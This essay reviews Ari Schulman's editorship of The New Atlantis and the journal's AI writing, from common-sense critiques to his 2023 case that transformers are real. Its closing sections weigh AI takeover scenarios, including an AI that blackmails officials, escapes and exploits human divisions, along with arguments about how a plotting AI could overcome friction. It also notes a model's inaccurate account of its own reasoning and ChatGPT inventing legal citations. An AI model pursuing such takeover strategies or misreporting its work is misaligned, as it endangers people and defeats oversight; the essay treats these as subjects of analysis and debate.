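# Ari N. Schulman's editorship of The New Atlantis and its coverage of AI

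## The journal, its editor and what it published on AI before ChatGPT

*The New Atlantis* is an American quarterly about the social, ethical and political side of science and technology. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a socially conservative advocacy group in Washington, founded it in 2003, and the Center for the Study of Technology and Society now publishes it. The name comes from Francis Bacon's utopian novella. An editorial in the first issue promised to steer between "euphoria and despair" over new technology, and to give readers a better sense of when to use technical power and when to limit it. The editors review what they print but do not send it out for scientific peer review.

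Readers have tended to judge the journal by its politics. Richard John Neuhaus, who edited the conservative journal *First Things*, called it "as good a publication as there is" for exploring bioethics and the human future. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin, writing in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2006, treated it as representative of a conservative movement she described as "mean-spirited, mystical, and emotional". Both judgments predate Schulman's editorship and concern bioethics more than computers.

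The journal named Ari N. Schulman editor on 5 September 2017, in *A Note to Our Readers* (2017). Schulman had already served as senior editor and executive editor, and had written for the journal on the philosophy of mind, the Ebola outbreak and how GPS changes travel. The previous editor, Adam Keiper, had cofounded the journal and run it for a decade. Keiper left for *The Weekly Standard* but stayed on the masthead as a senior editor. Schulman was also unusually prepared to cover AI. The School of Civic Leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, where Schulman is journalist-in-residence, lists degrees in computer science and English and a past job as an "ontological engineer" at Cycorp, the company behind the symbolic AI project Cyc. Symbolic AI is the older approach in which people write facts and rules into the machine by hand.

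Two early essays show the positions Schulman brought to the post. In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (2009), he argued that engineers build computers in separable layers, so that one can understand a program without knowing about transistors, and that nobody has shown that the mind can be separated from the brain in the same way. He left open whether a machine could think, but warned that if people achieve AI without understanding intelligence, "we will have no idea how to control it" or apply it to anything useful. Schulman had copies of the brain in mind, but trained neural networks also fit the description, and they have turned out to be hard to control but very useful. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Keiper and Schulman (2011) criticized the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI* is a forerunner of work on alignment, the problem of making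 an AI system do what people intend. They imagined a robot babysitter and a child who asks for ice cream. They argued that to guarantee the right answer, the robot would have to settle open questions in nutrition, psychology and parenting, and that no amount of computing could settle how to weigh the outcomes.

### Data and feeds

The point that calculation cannot supply the values it needs came back in the first years of Schulman's editorship, when the journal wrote more about data and platforms than about AI itself. Nick Barrowman (2018), a statistician at a children's hospital research institute in Ottawa, argued in *Why Data Is Never Raw* that people make data rather than find it. In a door-to-door survey of household incomes in a poor country, for example, families will understate their incomes if they suspect that the tax office wants the figures. If the poorest live partly by barter,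 the survey will misdescribe them most. The finished table shows none of these problems, and an analyst who calls it "raw" has stopped looking for them. Barrowman drew the political conclusion that no algorithm can determine which policy is best, because someone can always ask by whose values it is best.

In *How Tech Utopia Fostered Tyranny* (2019), Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, made a larger claim about the algorithms themselves. He began with riots in Sri Lanka. A rumour spread on Facebook that Muslims were putting sterilisation drugs in food, and over several days mobs burned dozens of mosques, shops and homes. A young journalist died in one of the fires. Facebook's ranking favoured posts that held people's attention, and fear and anger hold it best. In January 2018 the company had changed the ranking to favour posts from friends and family that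 "spark conversation", after testing the change in countries including Sri Lanka. Askonas observed that an inflammatory rumour shared by a cousin fits that description.

Askonas traced this to the designers' mistaken assumption that users arrive with their wants already formed and that the algorithm only measures and serves them. In fact, people want contradictory things, such as a decent night's sleep and another conspiracy video, and what they see shapes what they want next. A system that predicts what users will find useful therefore ends up determining it. Askonas found this logic taken to its conclusion in the Selfish Ledger, a 2016 concept video from a Google research lab. In the video, a user picks a goal, such as losing weight, and Google's services steer the user toward it, so a search for fast food brings up salad places. Later, the system starts to propose its own goals. Askonas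 saw a milder form of the same change in the move from web pages, which people chose to visit, to feeds, which come to them ranked by a model of who they are that they cannot inspect.

Askonas argued that authoritarian governments understood the technology better than its makers did. Software that tags friends in beach photos can also find dissidents in a crowd, and AI lets a regime apply just enough pressure at the lowest cost. He placed Silicon Valley's gentle nudging and the dictator's surveillance on "the same spectrum of invasiveness and manipulation".

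Askonas's account of the mechanism is persuasive, but I find the claim of inevitability less so. Askonas calls radicalisation on YouTube the "inevitable fruition" of serving preferences, yet remarks a few pages later that a London economist and a Pakistani shepherd may respond to the same design in vastly different ways.

 If that is so, local history did much of the work in Sri Lanka, and a handful of news reports cannot show how much.

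### The argument from common sense

The journal's fullest case against machine understanding in these years is the philosopher William Hasselberger's *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* (2021), a review of *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by the computer scientist Erik J. Larson. Hasselberger begins with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the founders of AI conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Symbolic AI tried to do this by deduction from hand-written rules, and could prove theorems but do little else. Machine learning uses induction, finding statistical patterns in many examples. Deep learning does this with large neural networks, and by 2021 it had produced AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and GPT-3, a large language model (LLM). An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text to predict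 what comes next, and can then converse, write and answer questions.

Larson objects that thinking also takes a third kind of inference, which the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction. It is the leap from puzzling facts to a hypothesis that would explain them. Copernicus made such a leap when he put the Sun at the centre before much data favoured it. Poe's detective Dupin makes one when he guesses that the murderer in the Rue Morgue is an orangutan. Nobody knows how to write abduction down as a set of rules or a statistical model, so Larson thinks that human-level AI must wait for a scientific breakthrough.

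Hasselberger illustrates the difficulty with a coffee mug. One could list facts about it endlessly, such as that it will break if it falls from the window but not onto the carpet, that it suits cocoa but not champagne, and that it took no part in the French Revolution. But when a gust of wind lifts the papers on the desk, the only fact that matters is that the mug can hold them down. Common sense is largely the ability to see which fact matters, and a longer list does not help with that. Language raises the same problem. If someone says, "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet," listeners know that "it" means the raincoat, and most never notice that it could also mean the bathtub.

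So far Hasselberger mostly agrees with Larson. But abduction still aims at a definite result, such as a solved case or a correct reading, and one can imagine training a program toward that, whereas conversation has no such target. Two people who start talking to pass the time in a lift may discover a shared interest and end up discussing something neither had planned to. To follow them, one needs concepts such as love, guilt and betrayal, which philosophers call "thick" because they combine thought, feeling and value. Hasselberger gives two reasons why sorting examples cannot teach these concepts. People know them from the inside, through what love or betrayal has done to their own lives. People can also grasp them more or less deeply, and no one can tell from statistics on human behaviour whether Othello loves Desdemona or is only obsessed with her. Hasselberger draws on the philosopher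 John Haugeland, who wrote that "computers don't give a damn", to conclude that only a creature to whom things matter can understand.

In 2021 this was a reasonable bet, and people in the field shared the doubt. The AI researcher Yejin Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, described AI as "narrow and brittle" for lack of common sense. But as a forecast of performance, it has failed. Current language models read the raincoat sentence correctly, discuss Othello's motives at length and keep up a wandering conversation, without anyone having first codified abduction. The argument's weak step seems to be the one about targets. Training on a fixed objective can produce conversation even if conversation itself has no fixed objective. Language models learned to converse by training on one such objective, predicting the next word, with some further training on human feedback.

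The claim about caring is harder to dismiss. A system might talk well about grief with nothing at stake, and no transcript could show whether it had anything at stake. But this claim concerns what machines are, while the mug and raincoat examples concerned what they can do, and Hasselberger does not keep the two questions separate. Hasselberger requires general AI only to "adequately imitate" human thought in one passage, but to have a life of its own to care about in another. Schulman was more careful in 2009 when discussing John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. Schulman did not dispute that a program could seem to understand without understanding, but called it a logical error to conclude that no program could ever understand.

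Hasselberger's practical worry was modest for the time. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others had spoken of existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. Hasselberger was more concerned that courts, hospitals and intelligence agencies were handing decisions to narrow systems with no grasp of human affairs, because people took those systems to be intelligent. More capable machines make blunders less of a concern, but they don't reduce the problem of responsibility and probably make it worse, since people have more reason to defer to a machine that is usually right.

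### Managers, simulated minds and human bots

Paul Dicken's *Surveillance Humanism* (2022) traced the worry about deference back to the nineteenth century. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines, held that mechanising mental work mainly benefited managers, because it broke a job into steps that an employer could watch and pay for separately. Dicken argued that "machine intelligence" has therefore always also meant what employers can learn about their staff from the machinery. He was reviewing *Human-Centered AI*, in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposes tools that empower people rather than replace them, and he examined which people they would empower. In Shneiderman's plan for cars, drivers would gradually yield to "supervisory control" from regional centres, and police could take over nearby vehicles in an emergency. Shneiderman also recommends appointing a "bias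 testing leader" to counter biased algorithms. Dicken asked who would define fairness for that person, which is the same question Barrowman raised about "best".

The review is better at identifying problems than at proposing solutions, and some of its force comes from making fun of management prose. Dicken also wrongly described Waymo as helping drivers rather than replacing them, when its cars were already carrying passengers in Arizona with nobody at the wheel.

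David Bentley Hart's *Reality Minus* (2022) returned to the nature of mind by criticising *Reality+*, in which the philosopher David Chalmers argues that conscious minds could exist inside simulated worlds. Chalmers holds that consciousness depends on how a brain's parts are organised, whatever they are made of. To support this, he imagines replacing a brain's cells a few at a time with simulated ones that behave exactly as the old ones did. The person would go on acting normally and saying that they felt normal, and Chalmers thinks it would be odd if their awareness faded while their behaviour stayed the same. Hart replied that this argument assumes what it should prove, namely that a neuron is the kind of thing a circuit can replace. He thought the procedure was more likely to be "a very slow process of suicide".

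Schulman had discussed a similar experiment in 2009 and concluded that replacing neurons would slowly kill the mind if a neuron does more than turn inputs into outputs. Hart reaches the same conclusion without that condition. Hart is right that nobody has shown a circuit to be an adequate substitute for a living cell. But in the review he also lists things he says no computation could reproduce, among them the mind's openness to revising its own concepts, mostly without arguing for these claims.

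Two shorter pieces in the Summer 2021 issue approached AI through human feelings. William Lombardo's *Losing Ourselves*, which the journal lists under *Mind & Human Nature*, discussed the prospect of loving machines and why it is "so sad". Kent Anhari's *Bot Anxiety* applied the Turing Test to people. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, and Anhari was struck by how many people now fail. Teenagers call each other "bots". Political opponents call each other "NPCs", after the video game characters that no human controls, and circulate bingo cards of the other side's predictable remarks. Anhari was partly answering Adam Elkus, who had written in the previous issue that a fear of chaotic human behaviour lay behind the policing of speech on social media. Anhari thought people instead feared that their neighbours were running a program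 and had never stopped to think about it. The essay is cultural observation and offers no evidence on how common the fear is.

### From contributors to a stance

It is hard to say whether all this amounts to an editorial position. The best evidence would be an essay on AI signed by the editor, but for most of these years there is none. The listed contents of The New Atlantis's ten issues from Winter 2020 to Fall 2022 include two pieces signed by Schulman, one on Covid "security theater" and one on the Centers for Disease Control. An editor's note in Winter 2021 introduced a series on rebuilding the culture's relationship with science and technology, which suggests a general outlook but not a view of neural networks.

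Repeated commissions are slightly better evidence of the journal's leanings. Askonas wrote for it again in 2022 and 2023, with a series on the loss of shared reality. Hart had already reviewed Daniel Dennett's work for the journal in 2017, under a subtitle about "five decades of majestic failure to explain consciousness". Magazine editors usually write the subtitles, and these lean toward skepticism, with "hype" used for deep learning and "depressing fantasy" for simulated minds. No title in the contents for 2020 to 2022 suggests that deep learning might amount to understanding.

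Still, Hart first wrote for the journal in 2004, long before Schulman ran it, and editors go back to people who write well and draw readers. They also publish disagreements. Anhari answered Elkus within one issue, and an essay by Nicholas Carr on fixing social media drew five replies in the next. A one-sided list of titles may reflect who was offering essays as much as what the editor believed. The contributors turned out to be a poor guide to Schulman's own views, since in the summer of 2023 Schulman wrote an essay on the new AI subtitled "This time, believe the hype."

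## Schulman's 2023 case that the new AI was real

*Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* (2023) opened "They're Here…", a symposium of eight pieces in the journal's Summer 2023 issue. Schulman argued that something new had happened, which most of the other contributors took for granted as they wrote about work, chatbots, law and predictions of apocalypse. The subtitle is bolder than the text, in which Schulman goes only as far as "might, just might, be the real deal". He bases his case on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies ChatGPT and most later language models.

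### Reasons for doubt

Schulman begins by siding with the sceptics. For decades, AI feats had impressed people until they looked at how the machines worked and found human labour or a simple trick. He calls this the man-behind-the-curtain effect. The literal case is the Mechanical Turk of 1770, a chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. IBM's engineers put great effort into tuning their computer Deep Blue against the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in particular, whom it beat in 1997. Tesla's Autopilot and the moderation software at Facebook, Twitter and YouTube also relied on large numbers of people to do what the software could not.

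Schulman credits the critique to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the first chatbot, ELIZA, and later the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). ELIZA imitated a bored psychotherapist by turning people's statements back on them. Users asked for privacy with it and told it their deepest secrets, even after Weizenbaum explained that it was a few hundred lines of code and understood nothing.

Schulman had his own, smaller disappointment with neural networks. As a computer science student in Texas in the 2000s, he built a course-planning site and used a neural network to match textbook lists to Amazon's listings, earning a little in referral fees. The network mostly worked, but whenever he adjusted it to fix one set of false matches, it produced three more. He could not imagine such a system becoming something grand, however many "neurons" or however much computing power it had.

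It is a pity that he never returns to that judgment in the essay, because a transformer is a neural network. Its designers arranged the parts differently, and companies then did add enormous numbers of neurons and amounts of computing power. The student had the right building blocks but drew the wrong conclusion from how a small version behaved. Anyone who looks at how a system works runs this risk, since a simple mechanism can still do something real.

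### The president's height and the wet raincoat

Schulman gives seven reasons for thinking transformers are different, starting with their breadth. No set of small changes would let Tesla's software run an air traffic control centre, but one chatbot could explain a green card application, write a Shakespearean sonnet, or explain the application in a sonnet. He somewhat overstates the exam results when he writes that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, scored in the 80th or 90th percentile on nearly every major academic test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports this for many tests, but puts the model in the bottom quarter on AP English Literature and below the 5th percentile in Codeforces programming contests.

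His example for language and context is the question "How tall was the president when JFK was born?", which Cyc could answer and its rivals could not. Search engines of the time usually returned 49 feet, the elevation of Kennedy's birthplace, Brookline, Massachusetts, because they looked for whatever the web most strongly associated with "tall", "JFK" and "born". Answering correctly requires finding the year Kennedy was born (1917), who was president that year (Woodrow Wilson), and how tall he was (5'11").

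Cyc could do this because its engineers had written down what each step requires. They had entered general truths, such as that every person has a height and every presidency has a beginning and an end, along with particular dates and heights. Doug Lenat, who led the project, counted 15 million rules and assertions, and the company said the work took 2,000 person-years. Cyc could also show its reasoning for people to check, while researchers usually could not lay out the reasoning of statistical systems. But someone first had to translate the question into Cyc's logical language. ChatGPT accepted it in ordinary English and worked out without asking that "the president" meant the president of the United States, not of Mexico or the ironworkers' union.

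WolframAlpha computes its answers from curated databases and hand-written rules, but Schulman treats it, like Google, as an example of AI that works by raw association. WolframAlpha's failure therefore shows that hand-built systems could miss the structure of the question too.

The harder problem is grasping what a question leaves unstated. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus noticed that computers could prove theorems and play chess but struggled with questions about children's stories that four-year-olds could answer. Dreyfus thought that understanding depends on background that nobody states and perhaps nobody could. For example, everyone assumes that the world did not begin five minutes ago, but hardly anyone has ever consciously thought so, and the list of similar assumptions is endless. Schulman calls this grasp of unstated background "posture" and contrasts it with a library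 of facts. People have to memorise that Lincoln came from Illinois, but not that the world is old.

Hasselberger had used the example of a raincoat left in the bathtub "because it was still wet" to show what machines lacked. Two years later, Schulman used it for the opposite purpose. To understand that "it" means the raincoat, a listener relies on several things. A wet raincoat, unlike a wet bathtub, needs special handling to dry. Leaving the coat in the bath helps dry the coat, not the bath. And someone who mentions leaving one thing in another is usually more concerned with the thing than with the place. Cyc's engineers could have typed in those three points, but the next sentence would have required others. ChatGPT usually got such sentences right, although nobody had typed in the points needed to understand them.

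A single sentence proves little, especially one that the journal had printed in 2021 and that might have been in a model's training data. A better test changes a word so that the answer changes too. If the speaker puts the raincoat in the bathtub because it was *empty*, "it" is the bathtub. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as an alternative to the Turing Test. Yejin Choi, who called AI brittle in 2022, had helped build WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 such problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it, while people score about 94%. So Schulman's anecdote did reflect a general ability, though one still below the human level in 2023.

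### Bluffing, simplicity and strange mistakes

ChatGPT also contradicted itself and invented sources, but Schulman counts even this partly in its favour. Mark Halpern had argued in the journal in 2006 that the mark of a thinker is giving responsive answers, not correct ones, and that no computer had come close to doing so. ChatGPT reminded Schulman of a student trying to impress, which is a familiar human failing. It could also state its assumptions and try to correct itself when someone pointed out a mistake. "It can account for itself," he writes, though he thought Cyc still had the advantage where reliability mattered most.

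That was too generous. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the network combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The reply was responsive in Halpern's sense, but unlike Cyc's explanations, it did not describe how the system had actually reached its answer.

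Schulman then examines the new AI himself and finds a general ability that came from a general way of learning. Earlier feats had either proved illusory on inspection, as ELIZA's did, or been real but narrow and laborious. *The New York Times* had trained small language models on an ordinary laptop in a few hours, one on Jane Austen and another on *Star Trek* scripts. Google DeepMind had taught small humanoid robots to play football, and he writes that their only instruction was to score. He also takes from the technology critic Tristan Harris the idea that one design was uniting the separate fields of text, image and sound, so that a breakthrough in one would help the others.

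Schulman's technical details do not hold up well. He objects to calling ChatGPT "glorified autocomplete" because conventional autocomplete predicts the likeliest next character or few, adds them to the text and starts again. Language models do much the same, but each piece they add is typically a word or part of one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), in which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, describes a model that takes in each piece it has generated before producing the next. The blogger aphyr compares LLMs to a phone's autocomplete in *The Future of Everything Is Lies*.

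Schulman also describes the treatment of word position as a key breakthrough, saying the model must "directly learn and predict" it. But in the 2017 design, position is a fixed signal that the designers add to the input. They added it because a transformer, unlike earlier networks, does not read words one after another. The main advance was attention, in which the network weighs how much the surrounding words affect each word's meaning. This lets the network connect "it" with "raincoat".

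Still, he was right to resist the word "glorified". The task is to predict the next word, but knowing the task isn't enough to know what a network must compute to do it well. To continue the sentence about JFK correctly, for example, the network must somehow arrive at Wilson.

The football robots are not evidence about transformers. Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at DeepMind trained them by trial and error in simulation, as they describe in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The researchers also gave the robots more help than one instruction. They trained scoring and getting up off the ground as separate skills before combining them, and rewarded intermediate behaviour as well as goals.

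Cheapness was the weakest part of the argument. A laptop model can pick up Austen's manner, but aphyr points out that companies train the large models "at great expense" on a huge body of web pages, books and songs. The models also relied on hidden human work. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a team of about 40 contractors who wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI adapted the method for ChatGPT. But the contractors did their work in advance and didn't answer users' questions themselves, and what they taught the model carried over to questions they had never seen.

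Schulman's last reason concerns mistakes. Image generators in 2023 gave people too many teeth and fingers. Schulman thought these mistakes looked like the work of something unfamiliar with human bodies that had almost fitted the parts into a coherent whole, rather than like errors of logic. The description is striking, but it is weak evidence, because a program that had only learned that a finger usually has another finger beside it would make the same mistake. Later image generators have largely stopped making it, and few people take that as a sign that they have become less foreign.

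### Performance and understanding

Schulman still declines to call the machines intelligent without qualification, writing that "transformers are not conscious, and so not intelligent in the full sense". He argues for neither the denial of consciousness nor the inference from it. The denial is more confident than anything he wrote in 2009, when he left open whether a machine could think. The inference needs a further premise, that only conscious beings can be fully intelligent. Intelligence can be defined that way, but the definition then has no bearing on what the machines can do, which is the subject of most of his seven reasons. Perhaps Schulman means that a grasp of the world comes in degrees and does not require experience, and wants to reserve full intelligence for creatures that have both. That would at least fit the preceding paragraph, where he likens the systems to "a highly foreign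 intelligence".

Many writers reject even the weaker claim. Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic* has insisted that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", a view that Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes as typical of one part of the left. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) claims that AI "can't replicate actual thought" and from there warns that employers will replace people with a tool that cannot do their jobs. The warning does not follow from the claim, since a machine might do a job without thinking. By contrast, the political scientist Yascha Mounk complains in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that serious publications are missing something as large as the Industrial Revolution. His point doesn't refute Harper's, because a machine can matter that much without understanding anything.

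More good answers won't settle whether the system understands, because Harper could accept every one of them as performance. If understanding requires experience, or a life in which things matter, as Hasselberger thought, then no test of performance can detect it, and nobody has agreed on another kind of test. But the sceptic may mean only that the system strings phrases together without an internal model of what they are about, which researchers can check by examining the system's internal workings. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, does this kind of research. In *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, he and Mounk discuss whether the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning it uses.

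Lindsey and colleagues ran such a check on a question much like the one about JFK, asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found network activity that stood for Texas, which the question never mentions, and this activity led to Austin. When they swapped it for the activity that stood for California, the model answered Sacramento. A network that had only learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin" would not have changed its answer this way, although the researchers also found some direct association alongside the two-step route. This is better evidence for Schulman's position than anything he had in 2023, but it concerns one small, well-defined inference. The background Dreyfus described was a whole way of being at home in the world, which he thought came from having a body and a life among other people, and no one has found that in a network.

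### What AI went on to do

AI's progress since 2023 has supported Schulman's claims about its capabilities. That year he cited a programmer who used an extension of ChatGPT to make a basic social media app in under three minutes. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the best public model succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people about an hour. These were mostly software tasks with checkable answers. The length of tasks that models could complete at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later models have gone well beyond an hour.

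AI's progress in mathematics has also changed the comparison with Cyc. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. AlphaProof combines a language model with learning by trial and error, and writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, much as they had to for Cyc's questions. Schulman had credited Cyc with rigour and ChatGPT with a loose, human sort of responsiveness. In AlphaProof, a language model proposed the steps and an older, rule-following kind of program checked each one, so people no longer have to choose between the two qualities, at least in mathematics.

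ChatGPT still made things up, however, like a student trying to impress. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. Courts have continued to punish lawyers for invented citations.

### The Tech Backlash

Schulman did not want belief that the new AI was real to lead to the wrong kind of alarm. His example was the mainstream criticism of social media over the previous decade, which he called the "Tech Backlash" and thought was both too fearful and too optimistic. Critics claimed that Facebook's targeted advertising had brainwashed half of America and taken Britain out of the European Union, though there had never been evidence that Mark Zuckerberg knew more than Madison Avenue about selling people things they don't want.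 The same critics supposed that better privacy rules, more transparency, fairer algorithms and new chief executives would solve the problem. This suited the companies, which could promise to do better without answering the charge that the product itself was bad.

He saw people preparing to repeat this with AI by treating it as a problem of misinformation, privacy or unequal effects on different groups. He objected that each of these frames is too narrow for a technology this general. James R. Ostrowski's *Shallowfakes*, which the journal published one issue earlier, had made part of this case by warning against exaggerating the threat of AI disinformation. Schulman does not show that the smaller problems are unreal, and someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm has good reason to care about unequal effects, whatever else AI turns out to be.

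Schulman asserts, more than he argues, that social media has proven "inherently antihuman". Askonas's 2019 essay in the journal came closer to arguing for this by describing how feeds shape the wants they are supposed to serve. Schulman thought it too early to judge AI the same way, but he already suspected that it would disrupt modern life far more than social media had.

### Schulman since 2023

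He has said little in public about AI's abilities since then. The journal's next issue included two essays by him, one on its readership and one on the Manhattan Project, and in September 2025 *The New York Times* published his profile of Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health. The New Atlantis' *Messages in a Bottle* (2026) mentions that he moderated a panel on AI and the development of human capacities at St. John's College in July 2025, which shows that he is interested in the subject without indicating his opinion.

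The Summer 2026 issue printed the founding document of the Council on AI Ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and lists Schulman among the council's nineteen members. An unsigned editor's note refers to the "remarkable advancement" of AI. Brian Boyd wrote the document, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), with contributions from two others. He writes of machines that "begin to surpass us" and also denies that chatbots can enter into anyone's inner life. That is close to Schulman's 2023 position that AI had real abilities but no consciousness, though his membership of the council doesn't mean he agrees with every sentence of the document.

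Schulman's belief in the technology's power seems to have lasted, since he probably would not have joined such a council or run that note if he had gone back to thinking of AI as a conjuring trick. It is harder to tell whether he has since decided if AI is inherently antihuman, because neither the note nor the council's document shows his view on that question.

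## The case against stories of AI apocalypse

Schulman's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis has only three sentences on existential risk. He called the risk the tech world's "central fixation" and wrote that people were right to worry about it. But he found it "still difficult to imagine a plausible path" from the new AI to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also thought focusing too much on this danger could lead people to play down more likely ones, such as upheavals in jobs.

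Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. A danger can deserve worry before anyone can explain how it would come about, and it can distract from other problems whether or not it is real. The claim about a plausible path is the weakest, as Schulman half admits by adding "as of yet". By 2023 many people had described such paths, and he did not say what was wrong with them. His imagination had also misled him about AI once before, when he was a student and dismissed neural networks.

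The claim about attention is easier to test. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated decisions, complained in a 2025 position paper that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models "already demand urgent governance". Like Schulman, the group said it took the long-term risks seriously. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for such a trade-off in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. That counts against Schulman's fear about the public, but legislators and foundations have limited time and money and may still neglect one problem for the other.

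### Elkus on friction

Adam Elkus did try to say what was wrong with the paths. His *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), part of the same symposium in The New Atlantis, takes up two of them. In one, sketched by the science writer Stuart Ritchie, an AI with no body persuades, bribes and blackmails people until rogue officers are holding cities hostage for it with nuclear weapons. The other comes from LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about existential risk takes place. In that scenario, a company builds a language model to make money, and the model learns to exploit people's weaknesses, turns to hacking and escapes. It works with China and Iran to bring down Western governments, then exploits conflicts inside Beijing to get more computing power.

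Elkus objects that both stories treat intelligence as actual power, when it is only potential power that takes hard work to turn into results. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for everything that makes plans go wrong in practice, such as false reports and broken equipment. Elkus thinks the greatest source of friction is other people, who have their own interests, are hard to predict and sometimes act against their own good. An AI without a body would depend on people for every physical act, so it ought to meet a great deal of friction, but in these stories only the humans do.

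The main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it in secret with a small circle and sidelined his military and policy advisers. He needed informants to tell him who would fight, collaborators to help run the country and agents to stir up unrest. But nobody could contradict him, so the informants told the spies what they wanted to hear, the spies did the same for senior officers, and the officers for Putin. Elkus calls this a "recursive chain of bullshit". Putin had a dictator's control over a large state but did not learn that the Ukrainians would resist.

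As a point about information, this is hard to dismiss. A cleverer planner draws better conclusions from the reports it receives, but it still lacks any fact that everyone along the chain has a reason to hide. A secret plotter is even worse off, because it can't ask openly or rehearse the plan to find its flaws. Each extra accomplice may also lie, panic or want more money.

People also cheat machines. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to make the companies' software raise fares, and much internet traffic consists of fake users clicking on fake content. An AI that learned about people from such data would learn much that was false, and the people it tried to deceive would have deceptive machines of their own. Even without deception, people are hard to control. During the Covid pandemic, agencies and universities with enormous combined brainpower failed, in Elkus's telling, to get Americans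 to wear masks, which should be easier than an AI conquering them. Besides working out the best policy, officials had to predict how millions of people would react to it, which policymakers have seldom done well.

Elkus admits that none of these objections "decisively refute" the scenarios, and says readers should not dismiss the fear of apocalypse. Elkus argues that the scenarios are bad science fiction because human vanity and unreason always help the machine and never hinder it. Elkus would prefer a black comedy in which a would-be Skynet simulates its takeover first. Hucksters swindle it, half its data turns out to come from other AIs, and ageing homeowners block its attempts to buy land. It decides to start with something easier and run a social media company, but fails at that too.

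The essay also offers a psychological explanation, which is that frictionless intelligence appeals to "nerds" frustrated by the real world. That may be true of some of them, but it is irrelevant to whether they are right.

### Testing the examples

Elkus's examples make a better argument against an orderly AI takeover than against a catastrophe. Friction kept Putin from getting what he wanted, but his war has still killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of people. An AI whose bid for power went wrong halfway might also do terrible harm. The example of the drivers is limited too, because they got higher fares out of the software but still relied on it for their next job.

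The masks are also a poor comparison because public health officials needed nearly everyone to comply, and the holdouts were enough to spoil the result. A conspirator needs only a few accomplices and can keep looking until it finds them. Elkus also exaggerates the officials' failure. In a Pew Research Center survey in August 2020, 85% of American adults said that they had worn a mask in shops all or most of the time over the past month. A conspirator that could persuade that share of the people it approached would have far more help than it needed.

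Human quarrels have also helped outsiders in the past. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then became a prominent critic of the company, collected some cases in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, knowing little about the place. Two years later the Aztec capital fell to an army made up mostly of the Aztecs' local enemies. Kokotajlo concluded that a fairly small lead in technology and experience can be enough if the other side is divided. Smallpox contributed much to the conquest of Mexico, and Cortés had the advantage of a body. Still, the case shows that Elkus needs to explain why people's divisions would hinder an AI more than they helped it, not just point out that people are difficult.

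### Copies, computers and consent

Those who take the risk seriously have mostly not replied to Elkus by name, but their writings contain answers. One is that the threat would come from many AIs rather than a lone mastermind. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei asks readers to picture a country of 50 million geniuses who think much faster than everyone else. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which is building such systems, warns that people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether they are mature enough to use it.

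Making many attempts can help a plotter overcome friction. A plot that fails 99 times in 100 might still succeed for someone who can try thousands of versions, although each failure also gives the authorities a chance to notice. Elkus anticipates part of this reply, saying that AIs acting as a distributed system might struggle to coordinate, as the public health agencies did. That is possible, but copies of one model start with the same training, whereas the agencies employed people with different bosses and careers.

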